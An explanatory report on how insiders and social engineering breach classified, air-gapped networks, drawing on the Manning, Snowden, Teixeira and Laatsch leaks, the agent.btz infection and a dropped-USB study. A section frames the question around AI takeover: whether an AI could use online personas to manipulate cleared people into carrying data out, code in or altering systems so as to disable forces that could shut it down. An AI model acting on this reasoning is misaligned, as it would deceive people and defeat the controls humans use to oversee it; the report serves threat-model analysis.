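# Insiders and social engineering as routes into classified systems

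## What separates a classified system from the outside, and how can a person defeat it?

A classified system is a computer or network that a government has approved to hold information restricted by law to authorised people. Governments keep these systems off the internet, lock and guard the rooms that house them, and check the background of anyone who will work on them. People cleared by these checks have still taken secrets out many times. In the best-known American cases of this century, Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all used access that their employers had given them.

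Security officials use the term "insider" for someone with authorised access who causes harm with it, whether on their own initiative, for someone else, or without knowing it. Outsiders who want an insider's help often use social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, information or help.

### Levels, clearances and need to know

In the United States, the president sets the basic rules for classifying information. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) established three levels. Information is Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage, and the subject must fall into a listed category, such as military plans, intelligence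 sources, or the weak points of installations and protective systems. Facts that are harmless individually can be classified together if they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone.

The scale measures only the harm that disclosure would cause. A network carries the label Secret because of what its contents would reveal to an enemy, and the label does not show how much harm someone could do by altering a file on the network or sending a false instruction over it. The order does tell agencies to ensure the integrity of information on their networks, but only in one short clause.

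Under the same order, a person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible after a background investigation (this is the clearance), the person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person must have a need to know, meaning that their job requires the information. For especially vulnerable information, agencies can set up special access programmes with stricter entry criteria and a deliberately short list of members.

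Eligibility and the signed agreement are matters of record, but need to know is a judgement. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the service's investigation of the Teixeira leak, describes how that judgement has decayed. The older rule relied on an authorised holder to decide whether to hand a particular document to a colleague, but on a network readers find documents themselves by searching. Investigators found staff who believed that a Top Secret clearance and a login entitled them to examine whatever they could find. Computer technicians were a particular difficulty because they need access to a system to maintain it but don't need the intelligence stored on it, and the same login can open both.

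Cleared people do classified work in secure rooms. The most sensitive intelligence is categorized as Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which agencies divide into compartments and confine to approved rooms or buildings called SCI facilities (SCIFs). People badge in and leave their phones outside. In an "open storage" facility, material can stay out on desks and shelves because the room is secured well enough that no safe is needed.

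Security practice in such a room can be laxer than the rules require. The Air Force Inspector General reports that inspectors took feedback from 199 people at the Massachusetts air base where Teixeira worked. Members of the unit described following one another through doors without using their badges, leaving classified terminals unlocked, and trusting co-workers without checking what they had permission to see. These findings cover one wing, which was inspected because something had gone badly wrong there, so they don't show how lax practice usually is.

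### SIPRNet and JWICS

Two American networks recur in almost every public case. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information up to the Secret level for the Defense and State Departments. The Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, describes it as the Defense Department's classified version of the civilian internet, with the same protocols, web pages and email. SIPRNet's Top Secret counterpart, JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System), also carries SCI and serves both the intelligence agencies and the military.

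Both systems connect computers at many sites so that a user at one base can read pages posted by an office on another continent. The boundary therefore runs around the whole network, and someone with authorized access at any point on it may be able to reach much that is unrelated to their job.

The separation is also less physical than the word "gap" suggests. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists both SIPRNet and NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network, among the services of a single Defense Information Systems Network. Encryption keeps classified traffic separate where it shares long-distance lines with other traffic. A briefing published by the National Defense Industrial Association describes networks separated "physically, logically, and administratively" and calls each one a security domain.

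### What an air gap stops, and what has to cross it

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. The US government's glossary of security terms, issued by the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015), defines it as a separation in which the two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them "only manually, under human control".

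This isolation is a strong defence against a remote attacker. Someone on the internet cannot scan the protected machine for weaknesses or send it a malicious message, and a stolen password is of little use without access to a terminal. If a hostile program does get in, it has no connection through which to send out data or receive new instructions, so its makers must decide in advance what it will do.

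But a gap that nothing ever crossed would make the system useless. CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre on cybersecurity, points out that classified information has no value unless decision-makers can see it. Some decision-makers use other networks or belong to allied forces with different clearances. Data must also come in. TechTarget's *air gapping* explains that software on an isolated machine cannot update itself, so administrators have to download patches elsewhere and install them by hand. New hardware arrives from factories, and repairers, contractors and newly posted staff come in every week.

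Policy also pushes agencies to share classified material. The order that forbids anyone to take it off official premises without authorisation also requires agencies to make it accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to those who qualify. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Cross-Domain Solutions 101* lists a failure to share information among the key reasons for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many officials would see an agency that sealed its networks more tightly as repeating that failure.

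Data crosses legitimately by two main routes. In the first, which engineers call sneakernet, an authorised person copies files to removable media such as a disc or drive, carries it to the other system and loads it there. The second is a cross-domain solution, a device that links networks of different classification and controls what passes between them. Both routes do the same job, and Nick Bachicha, who leads work on such systems at Sandia National Laboratories, counts hand-carried media as a cross-domain method too.

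AFRL describes several kinds of device. A diode lets data flow in one direction only. A guard filters traffic in both directions. An access solution moves no files and lets a user view several separate networks from one desk, each in its own sealed-off virtual machine. The filters check traffic leaving the more secret side for information that ought to stay there, and traffic entering it for attacks hidden inside files. According to the National Security Agency's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the office of that name maintains the security requirements for these devices, oversees their testing and researches threats to them.

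Strictly speaking, a network has no air gap where an automatic guard connects it to another network, because data can cross there without a person moving it. Officials and journalists more loosely call any network air-gapped if an outsider cannot reach it from the internet, which does little harm as long as people remember that the guards are there.

CNSS defines filtering as inspecting data and deciding whether it meets a predefined policy. A filter can therefore stop a file whose markings or format break a rule, but it cannot detect that an officer submitted an ordinary file because a stranger had lied to her. Manual transfer depends even more on people. *A Better Air Gap*, by the computer scientist Spinellis, describes an air gap as essentially a manually operated firewall whose operator inspects everything that crosses. By that description, anyone who can corrupt or fool the operator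 can get through the firewall.

### Carrying out, carrying in and acting inside

A person can defeat the boundary in three ways, which differ considerably in what they require of an attacker and what they achieve.

Carrying out means removing data. An everyday example is an employee who leaves a portable drive full of client records on a train. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes misplaced storage devices among its examples. Carrying out takes no technical skill beyond reading a screen, because a person can write the data down or memorize it, and no filter inspects memory. The original stays in place and keeps working. A military whose plans have leaked may have to change them, but its commanders still control its ships and radios.

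Carrying in means introducing code or data. In an ordinary office, someone might open an attachment that contains a virus. On an isolated network, the nearest equivalent is a technician who loads an infected drive. That person only gets the code onto the network. Somebody still has to write the payload, the part of the malicious code that produces the intended effect on the target, for a system they may never have seen and cannot watch.

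An insider acts inside a system by using authorised access to change something, as when a payroll clerk raises his own salary. CISA's examples include changing data and deleting code that an organisation needs for its regular operations. Nothing crosses the system's boundary, so the guards and diodes there don't stop these changes. The insider's permissions limit what he can do, and the most dangerous acts also require a second authorised person, a rule called two-person control.

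News reports tend to call all three a "breach", but success at one is little evidence that a person could do the others. Removing hundreds of thousands of documents would not show that anyone could have carried a working weapon in, or that the person who copied the documents had the authority to change an order.

### Volunteers, recruits, the deceived and the careless

Insiders also differ in the part an outsider plays in the harm they do. A volunteer acts on their own initiative, out of conviction, grievance, vanity or a wish for money, and may never deal with an enemy. A recruited insider knowingly works for someone else, who has paid, persuaded, befriended or threatened them. A deceived insider does what an outsider wants without understanding what they are doing or for whom. A careless insider breaks a rule or makes a mistake that is not part of anyone's plan, though someone may benefit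 from it.

CISA defines insider threat to include harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly", and divides it into intentional and unintentional kinds, with recruitment by outsiders as a "collusive" subset of the intentional. It classes opening a virus-laden attachment in a phishing email as an accident, like mistyping an address. Security Magazine likewise groups negligence with outside manipulation. This grouping is sensible for a manager deciding whom to discipline, since neither employee meant any harm, but it obscures a difference in what an adversary can bring about. An adversary can only wait for carelessness, but can choose the time, target and content of a deception.

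Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) provides one of the few counts of how often outsiders prompt insiders to act. Of the roughly 1,100 malicious insiders it covers, outsiders had recruited or induced 157, or 14 per cent. A larger number, 238, had colluded with at least one outsider. The count is only a loose guide to classified work. It lists business competitors as recruiters in 29 cases, which suggests that much of it concerns ordinary companies. It also leaves out insiders who were deceived or careless, and cases that nobody caught. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that outsiders prompt most insider harm.

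Even senior insiders can mishandle sensitive material through carelessness, without any outsider manipulating them. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) recalls that CISA's acting director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT, under a temporary exception to his department's rules. On 9 September 2026, the agency revised its main guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020, and the new text covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees. The guide is for organisations of every sort, and it warns about AI manipulation but includes no finding that it works on people who hold clearances.

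### Why the matter arises for AI takeover

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain decisive control over humanity against its will. In many versions, the AI must at some point neutralise armed forces that would otherwise shut it down or destroy the machines it runs on, and those forces plan and command over networks that it cannot reach from the internet. The AI is usually expected to get in through hacking capability, the technical skill to enter, move through and control computer systems without authorisation. Manipulating people with security clearances is a possible substitute. They have phones, social media accounts and private worries, and an AI could approach them through an online persona, an identity that exists only in messages, calls or profiles and whose holder the target has never met. The question is whether getting them to carry data out, carry code in or change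 something inside would reduce the hacking capability that a takeover requires, and if so, which of those three acts would reduce it.

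## How did Manning, Snowden and Teixeira get data out?

All three copied material on their work computers and carried it out of the building. Chelsea Manning used rewritable discs, Edward Snowden used removable media, and Jack Teixeira took paper home.

The main official record of each case has its own slant, and all three are more dependable on how the copying worked than on why anyone did it. Manning described her conduct to a military judge who was deciding whether to accept her guilty plea. A congressional committee that wanted Snowden put on trial wrote the fullest account of his case. The Air Force Inspector General studied how Teixeira's unit had allowed him to continue, and left his motives to the FBI.

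### Manning's discs

Manning enlisted in the US Army in 2007 and went to Iraq as an intelligence analyst for a brigade in eastern Baghdad. In *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry*, Manning (2013) told the court how she copied documents there and passed them to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material.

Manning's job as an analyst was to turn raw reports into briefings for commanders. She had what she called "unlimited access" to two databases of military reporting, one for Iraq and one for Afghanistan, which held millions of records and served thousands of soldiers, civilians and contractors. Her superiors expected analysts to search widely. In late December 2009 her section received an email with a link to the State Department's diplomatic cables on SIPRNet and instructions to use them. By her account, her job allowed her to read almost everything she later leaked.

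Manning's copying started as ordinary work. The laptops crashed often and the network was slow, so analysts learned in training to keep backups, on disc if the files were large. Over a few weeks around the new year, Manning exported the databases' tables of "significant activities", brief field reports of attacks, casualties and other events. She could export a month of reports at a time while doing other tasks, and each table took about a week. She labelled the discs and kept them in the open in the secure facility's conference room so that colleagues could use them when the network was down. She told the court that she had no plan to release anything then.

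On 8 January 2010, Manning carried the disc out in a pocket of her uniform at the end of her shift. She copied the files to her own laptop in her living quarters and returned the disc at the start of her next shift. Later that month she went home on leave with the files on her camera's memory card. She called the Washington Post, where a reporter didn't seem to take her seriously, and left a message at the New York Times that nobody answered. On 3 February she uploaded the reports to WikiLeaks.

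Back in Iraq she kept the same routine into May. She burned files to a disc at work, carried it to her quarters and uploaded the contents. In this way she passed on a video of a 2007 helicopter attack that killed two Reuters employees, assessments of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, an investigation of an airstrike in Afghanistan, and about 250,000 diplomatic cables. For the prisoner assessments and the cables she used wget, a free program that can download a long list of web pages unattended. She downloaded the cables from 28 March to 9 April, running wget in the background while she did her daily work.

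No security measure caught Manning. On 3 May she copied the newest cables, but the file became corrupted in the transfer. On 8 May, four months after she took the first disc out of the room, the Army removed her from the facility because of an altercation, before she could copy the cables again. She told a stranger online, a former hacker named Adrian Lamo, what she had done. He reported her, and Army investigators arrested her later that month.

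### Snowden's downloads

According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), Snowden quarrelled repeatedly with his supervisors while working as a computer technician for the CIA. In March 2009 the NSA looked him up in the clearance database that the intelligence agencies share and gave him access. Because of an entry added to the database after that check, the CIA refused in 2010 to give him access to its information as a contractor. A routine reinvestigation finished in 2011 and found nothing of concern, but the investigators never spoke to his CIA supervisors.

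From the spring of 2012, Snowden worked at the NSA's centre in Hawaii as a systems administrator for the contractor Dell. Administrators keep computers and networks running, and their accounts give them access to files that ordinary users cannot open. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers.

According to the committee, Snowden began downloading in bulk on 12 July 2012. He used wget, as Manning had, and a similar tool called DownThemAll. Both were already on the NSA's classified networks for administrators to use. Where internal web pages ran in numerical order, he wrote a simple script to collect them all. The committee concluded that none of his methods for gathering information needed "advanced computer skills".

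Snowden then went further than his job required, using his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal network drives and asking several co-workers for their security credentials so that he could reach information that was closed to him. The committee calls these co-workers unwitting, and one of them lost their clearance and resigned. In 2014, Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. If the committee is right, he used social engineering on cleared people inside a secure building, with the advantage of being their colleague.

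In 2012 another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was far fuller than most people's and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave a reason that fitted his duties. His copying didn't trigger the NSA's automatic alerts for abnormal traffic, because his job was to move large quantities of data between servers.

Snowden still had to get the files off the network. NSA Hawaii was replacing desktop computers with terminals that had no storage, but some desks had a hybrid, a physical computer meant only for running a virtual one. Snowden asked for a hybrid in late August 2012 and needed no special approval, because they were common there. The committee describes the arrangement as a loophole that let him move data to removable media, and it keeps the details classified.

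Snowden also widened his access by applying for other jobs. In September 2012 he took a test for the NSA unit that breaks into foreign networks. He passed after finding the questions and answers among the files he had taken, but thought the pay was too low. In March 2013 he joined another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst of foreign hackers, which let him read more documents. His new desk had no hybrid computer, so he drove twenty minutes to his old desk after hours to take the documents out.

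On 15 May 2013 Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid medical leave. Four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June, when he failed to return, and reported him to NSA security on 5 June. The Guardian published the first story from his documents the same day, almost eleven months after he began downloading in bulk.

According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden copied and took about 1.5 million documents from JWICS and the NSA's internal network. This number is the intelligence agencies' assessment. The committee's review gives it as both "more than" and "nearly" 1.5 million, and *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), the statement that accompanied the review's publication, gives "an estimated" 1.5 million.

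Snowden gave journalists fewer documents than he took, and the number is less certain. In 2013 Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, put it at between 50,000 and 200,000. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned less than a tenth of one per cent of the 1.5 million he took, or fewer than 1,500 documents. Snowden maintains that he never shared the whole collection with anyone. The Defense Department couldn't tell who held what, so it reviewed all 1.5 million as though an enemy might have them.

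### The dispute over the committee's account

The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both endorsed the review, but it is weak evidence about Snowden himself. To avoid interfering with a prosecution, staff didn't interview him or the people he had worked with. They spoke instead to officials who had read reports of interviews with his co-workers and supervisors.

The committee's summary also goes further than its evidence in places. The committee accuses Snowden of lying about a high-school equivalency certificate that he "never" obtained, but acknowledges in a footnote that one of his associates claimed to have seen official records showing that he had passed. The committee relied on one NSA security official for its statement that he left Army training with shin splints, not broken legs.

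Snowden rejected the findings when the declassified text came out. He wrote that the committee was accusing him "without evidence" of working with Russian intelligence, according to The Cipher Brief's *Hill Report NSA Leaker Snowden Maintains Contact with Russian Intel Services*. The national security blog emptywheel reviewed the text page by page in its *Working Thread* and objected, among other things, that it omitted public statements that there was no evidence of a foreign tie. The blog also took the intelligence agencies' decision not to assess the damage from the unpublished documents as a sign that they believed those documents were secure. The committee had treated the same decision as negligence, but both interpretations are guesses about the officials' reasons.

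The committee's total of 1.5 million documents excludes 374,000 blank ones from an Army message system. The blog also says that a fifth of what Snowden took was blank, which is right if the blank documents are added to the total, but this does not reduce the committee's figure.

These objections concern his honesty, motives, foreign contacts and the harm he did. Only the objection about the co-workers' credentials bears on the committee's description of the copying. That description came from the NSA's forensic reconstruction of his activity on its networks, which is a better source than office recollections, although nobody outside the government can check it.

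### Teixeira's colleagues

Teixeira's job was further from intelligence work than Manning's. He enlisted in the Air Force in 2019 and maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. His maintenance login also opened the intelligence on JWICS. The Air Force Inspector General pieced together this sequence:

- On 29 June 2021, officials approved him for Top Secret and SCI material. He started full-time federal duty as a computer specialist on 1 October.
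- Around February 2022, by the FBI's estimate, he began posting classified information to a chat group on Discord, a social media platform. At first he posted rewritten paragraphs of text.
- In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites. His supervisor heard about it, but nobody made a written record.
- On 15 September 2022, a member of the unit saw him reading intelligence again and writing on a sticky note. Colleagues told him to shred the note, and never checked what it said or whether he had destroyed it. His supervisor and another member wrote a memorandum, and he received an order to stop.
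- On 25 October 2022, he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer some himself, apparently from Top Secret material. He claimed that the information was also available from open sources. His superiors ordered him to "cease and desist", and someone wrote a second memorandum.
- Around January 2023, he began posting photographs of documents with Top Secret markings, some showing troop locations in a current war. He had reportedly become afraid that someone would catch him transcribing at work, so he took the documents home to photograph.
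- On 30 January 2023, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence once more. A third memorandum followed.
- On 13 April 2023, FBI agents arrested him.

Teixeira's leak came to light in spring 2023, when his photographs of classified documents spread from a chat group to more public parts of the internet. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a fifteen-year sentence.

The people around Teixeira had seen enough to stop him. After the January incident, more senior members of the squadron learned of three of the four episodes and discussed what to do. They gave security officials what the Inspector General calls a "substantially minimized" account, without the memoranda, and the officials took no further action. The members who held back the details feared that security officials might "overreact". The Inspector General found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood their duty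 to report and intentionally failed to do so.

Inconsistent regulations confused other members of the unit. Some believed that telling a supervisor was enough, when the rules required them to tell a security official. Investigators had also found some negative information in Teixeira's background check, but they didn't routinely share such details with units, and his commanders never learned that he might need closer monitoring.

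Teixeira's unit had made his reading look normal. It encouraged its computer specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered. They learned more than they needed to know, and their attendance made it awkward to challenge a technician who was interested in the content. At night, when no intelligence mission was running, a crew of three might be the only people in the building, there to monitor the heating and ventilation and answer the telephones. One of them could be alone for hours, and there were no controls on what any of them printed.

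The Inspector General estimates that prompt reporting could have shortened the leak by several months. It wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the FBI dates Teixeira's first posts to about five months before anyone is known to have noticed what he was reading.

### The three cases side by side

| | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | NSA contractor: systems administrator, then analyst | Air National Guard computer technician |
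| What the job let them see | Two war-reporting databases and much else on SIPRNet, as part of the work | NSA's internal network and JWICS; colleagues' drives, beyond what the work required | JWICS, for maintenance and not for its content |
| How material left | Rewritable discs in a pocket | Removable media, from a hybrid desktop computer | Rewritten text, then paper documents taken home |
| Volume | Hundreds of thousands of documents, about 250,000 of them diplomatic cables | About 1.5 million removed; fewer than 1,500 in the press by August 2016 | No count from the Inspector General |
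| First removal to discovery | Under five months | Almost eleven months from the first bulk download | About fourteen months from the first posts; about three from the first photographs |
| What ended it | Removal from the room after an altercation; arrest after Lamo's report | He left the country and the Guardian published | The photographs spread and the FBI arrested him |

Stricter enforcement of need to know would have affected the three differently. Teixeira's job did not require him to read intelligence, and a system that let him repair JWICS without opening its pages would have stopped him. Snowden's employers could have blocked his access to other people's drives. But Manning was supposed to read widely, and the Army would have had to change what an analyst does to keep her from the war reports.

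None of them needed much technical skill. Anyone who has burned a disc and used a download program could have done most of what Manning did, and Teixeira needed only a printer. Snowden had to understand how his workplace monitored its computers, as administrators ordinarily do. But all three already had authorized access to the computers and the workplace. Their cases are good evidence that an insider can copy secrets without hacking, but they don't show how an outsider would get an insider's help.

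The intervals in the table are probably a poor guide to how long leaks usually last, because the famous cases over-represent people who wanted others to read what they had taken. Such people tend to expose themselves. Snowden chose when to reveal himself, Manning confided in someone, and Teixeira's photographs spread beyond the group he had shared them with. Someone who passed documents quietly to one recipient might go unnoticed for much longer, and might never appear in a public record.

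### Laatsch and Rahman

After Snowden's leaks, Congress and the agencies tightened controls on administrators and removable media. Two cases from the past few years show that people could still get secrets out.

Nathan Laatsch was a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. He held a Top Secret clearance and worked with the agency's Insider Threat Division, which deals with employees who might leak secrets. In March 2025 the FBI received a tip that someone had emailed a friendly foreign government to offer classified information, in protest at the Trump administration. An FBI agent then posed as an official of that government. The Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, issued on the day of Laatsch's arrest, describes what he did next.

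Laatsch copied classified information by hand onto a notepad at his desk and took the notes out of his workspace over about three days. He typed them up, put the documents on a thumb drive and left it in a park in northern Virginia on 1 May, where FBI agents collected it. A week later he asked for citizenship of the foreign country in return. The agent told him on 14 May that they were ready to receive more. Starting the next day, Laatsch copied further pages while logged in to his classified workstation, folded them and hid them in his clothing. The FBI arrested him on 29 May after he made a second delivery.

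He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 (Cullum, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*, 2026). He faces a maximum penalty of life in prison and is due to be sentenced on 27 January 2027 (Gokmen, *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*, 2026). The first delivery contained nine documents and the second more than 20 (JNS, *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*).

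That is about thirty documents, against Manning's hundreds of thousands. The Justice Department doesn't explain why he wrote them out by hand. Tighter control of discs and drives is a likely reason, and if so, the reforms had reduced how much one person could take but hadn't stopped documents from getting out. Thirty documents are enough for many purposes, since a single page can reveal a war plan or the name of a source, and a person who knows which page matters doesn't need wget. The short time between his offer and his arrest is less encouraging than it looks, because he happened to write to a government from which word reached the FBI. Nothing in the public account suggests that anyone at the DIA saw him copying.

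Asif Rahman's case has fewer public details. He had worked at the CIA since 2016 and had Top Secret and SCI clearance. According to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*, he pleaded guilty to keeping Top Secret information and passing it to people not entitled to it, and the information appeared on a social media platform in October 2024. That was eighteen months after Teixeira's arrest.

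### Whether anyone recruited them

Manning told the court that she had made "my own decisions" and that nobody at WikiLeaks pressed her for more. She had carried her first disc out before she had any private dealings with WikiLeaks, and she tried two newspapers before turning to it. But outsiders influenced what she looked for. She searched the diplomatic cables for Iceland because people in the WikiLeaks chat room were discussing a banking dispute there, and she sent WikiLeaks the cable she found. After submitting the helicopter video, she talked almost daily with someone at WikiLeaks whose name she never learned. She felt that they were becoming friends, though she later thought the friendship had meant more to her than to him. In March she asked him whether the prisoner assessments would be useful, heard that they might be, and downloaded them the same day.

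When American prosecutors charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, they alleged that he had encouraged Manning to take more and had agreed to help crack a password that would have let her log in under another name. They didn't allege that the attempt succeeded. Assange pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. Even by the prosecutors' account, Manning began as a volunteer and Assange's encouragement came later.

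Snowden also made the first approach. He wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald under a pseudonym in December 2012, nearly five months after he started copying in bulk. Suspicion about him centres on Russia, where he has lived since June 2013. The House Intelligence Committee states that he has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since he arrived in Moscow. He told an interviewer that he had rebuffed Russian officials in 2013 and that they had mostly left him alone since. Contact after he fled would not show that Russia had recruited him beforehand, and nothing in the published text of the committee's review establishes that it did. The committee complained that the intelligence agencies' damage assessment never considered whether he was a foreign agent.

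There is no sign that anyone recruited Teixeira. The Inspector General identified Teixeira's own deliberate actions as the primary cause of the leak. He shared classified information with an online group that discussed wars and world affairs.

Laatsch's case is the most useful of these for judging what a stranger can achieve through messages. An FBI agent posing as a foreign official got Laatsch, a cleared employee of an insider threat office, to copy secrets, leave them in a park and then do it again on request. But Laatsch had volunteered before the agent first wrote to him. The operation shows that an online persona can direct someone who is already willing, which is much easier than persuading someone who isn't.

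### Whether any of them altered a system

None of the official accounts describes Manning, Snowden, Teixeira or Laatsch changing the intelligence they read and copied, sending a false instruction or sabotaging a network.

Manning downloaded wget and a file-compression program on a computer connected to the military's unclassified network, then used a disc to move them to her classified SIPRNet workstation. Both were ordinary tools that helped her store and copy data, and she made no attempt to conceal the compression program. Discs could bring software onto the workstation as well as carry data out, and she mentions no check on what they brought in.

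Snowden had more power to change systems, and there are two small examples of his using it. At the CIA, around the time of his own performance review, he tampered with the fonts in the review software, and his superiors recalled him for a talking-to. In June 2012, about three weeks before the bulk downloading began, he installed an update on a group of classified servers to fix a security weakness. A manager complained that he hadn't tested it first. The servers crashed, and several NSA sites lost access to the network. Installing the update was part of his job, and the committee treats the episode as a mistake followed by an office quarrel.

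## Can people carry code in as well as data out?

Code has crossed air gaps many times, usually on a thumb drive that somebody plugged in. Carrying code in is no harder than carrying documents out. Manning, for example, brought her download tool into SIPRNet on a disc.

The difficulty comes once the code is inside. A stolen document is useful as soon as somebody outside can read it, but code still has to do what its author intended before anyone notices. Delivery, which means getting code onto the target and running, is therefore a separate job from building the payload, and an insider can do it without being able to help with the payload.

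### The 2008 infection of American networks

In October 2008, NSA analysts detected a signal from a program inside SIPRNet that was trying to contact a computer on the internet for instructions. The same program had infected JWICS. It had been circulating on the internet for months, and a Finnish security firm had named it agent.btz after it was found on a NATO government's military computers that June. Nakashima (2011) reconstructed the episode for the Washington Post in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, mainly from interviews with current and former officials.

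Agent.btz spread by thumb drive. An infected computer copied it to any drive plugged into it, and the drive then infected the next computer. The program was unsophisticated. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) described it as a variant of a three-year-old worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) whose risk the security firm Symantec had rated very low.

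Accounts differ a little on how the malware got in. Lynn (2010), then deputy secretary of defense, gave the Pentagon's version in *Defending a New Domain*, which was that someone had inserted an infected drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. According to CHDS, a homeland security centre, he added in a talk in New York that the person had been moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Officials who spoke to Nakashima pointed to Afghanistan, which had the most infections. They thought it likely that a soldier, official or contractor had used a drive in an internet café and later in a classified machine. Investigators retrieved thousands of thumb drives, many of them infected, but never identified the one that first brought the malware in.

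If the officials were right, nobody had to persuade or deceive anyone. Somebody broke a rule, and the code travelled with their files.

The infection is well established, but what the code achieved is less clear. Lynn called it a "digital beachhead" from which data could be transferred to servers under foreign control. But agent.btz needed instructions from a controlling computer on which files to take and how to send them. Officials told Nakashima that they had no evidence that it ever reached one or put secret documents in enemy hands. An officer who worked on the response told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the program had taken and whether any of it had got out.

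The program's search for instructions also exposed it. The NSA team that had spotted its signals wrote software to answer them with an order to shut down, and the order worked on a test server the next afternoon. Clearing agent.btz from every infected machine, an effort the military named Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and couldn't get an answer in over a month. The Pentagon banned thumb drives from November 2008 to February 2010. The ban annoyed officers in the field who used the drives to download combat imagery, and it was still in force when Manning carried out her first disc.

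The military thus spent more than a year dealing with a simple worm that may have stolen nothing. That is real harm, though far short of an attacker controlling anything on the network.

Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. Several people who had fought the infection told Shachtman they found this hard to support. Lynn replied that the code was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" but declined to say more. American officials suspected Russia, which denied it. Some former officials thought criminals might have written the program, in which case it reached two classified networks without anyone targeting them.

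### Dropped drives

An attacker can plant infected drives where people will find them. To see how often this would work, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues dropped 297 harmless drives on a large university campus (*Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, 2016).

The researchers scattered the drives over three days in April 2015 in thirty places at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, including car parks, corridors, classrooms and pavements. Some drives had no label, some had keys attached, some had a return address, and others were marked "confidential" or as exam solutions. The files on them were web pages disguised as documents and photographs. When someone opened one on a computer with an internet connection, it loaded an image from the researchers' server, which recorded the opening. The page then explained the study and offered the finder $10 to answer a survey.

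People took 290 of the drives (98 per cent) and opened files on 135 (45 per cent). The median time from drop to opening was 6.9 hours, and the shortest was under six minutes. Tischer and colleagues put the attack's success rate between those two percentages, because someone could have plugged in a drive without opening a file. But people returned 36 drives without ever connecting them, which lowers the maximum to about 86 per cent.

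Enticing labels made no significant difference to how often finders opened the drives. They opened 50 per cent of those marked confidential and 45 per cent of the unlabelled ones. They opened only 29 per cent of those with a return address, perhaps because they could find the owner without looking inside. Of the 62 people whose survey answers the researchers used, 68 per cent said they had wanted to return the drive and 18 per cent said they were curious. Most took no precautions, though one said they had used a university computer to limit the risk.

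These rates do not transfer directly to a secure room. Most of the people who answered the survey were students, and only seven were staff. They faced no prosecution for plugging in a drive and mostly had no reason to think about spies. People ordinarily try a found drive at home, but a finder with a clearance would have to break the rule against bringing it in and then connect it to a classified machine. The experiment could not have counted a file opened on an isolated computer, because its files reported back over the internet. The drives also ran no code, so the study measured curiosity and helpfulness but did not test the technical part of an attack.

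Even on the campus, a user of the university's Reddit forum said on the second day that they had found several drives and told an IT group. People kept opening drives after that, but at a military base one such report could start an investigation. An attacker needs only one success, and agent.btz is evidence that people with security training sometimes connect the wrong drive. Scattering drives is still a poor way to reach a particular computer, since the attacker cannot choose who picks one up.

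### Malware built for air-gapped networks

Some attackers write software specifically to cross air gaps. ESET (2021), an antivirus company, reviewed all 17 families of such malware then publicly known, some written 15 years apart. All 17 used USB drives to move data across the gap, and all attacked Windows. Academic researchers regularly demonstrate ways to get data out of an isolated computer without a drive, but ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that had used any of these methods.

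Most of these families need no agent at the target. They first infect an ordinary internet-connected computer, often through a malicious email. When an employee plugs a thumb drive into that computer, the malware hides a copy of itself on the drive. The employee later unknowingly carries the malware to the isolated network as part of their work. A rarer design, which ESET calls "offline", uses no internet-connected computer. Someone on site prepares the drive, takes it in, and brings the stolen data back.

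The code then has to start running on the isolated machine, and ESET found three ways attackers managed this. Some exploited a flaw in Windows so that the code ran without anyone opening it. Others disguised it as a document or a software installer and relied on a legitimate user to open it. In the remaining cases, a person with access to the machine deliberately started the hidden program. The first method requires technical skill or a flaw that someone else has found, while the third requires a willing insider, so an insider can replace an exploit at this one step.

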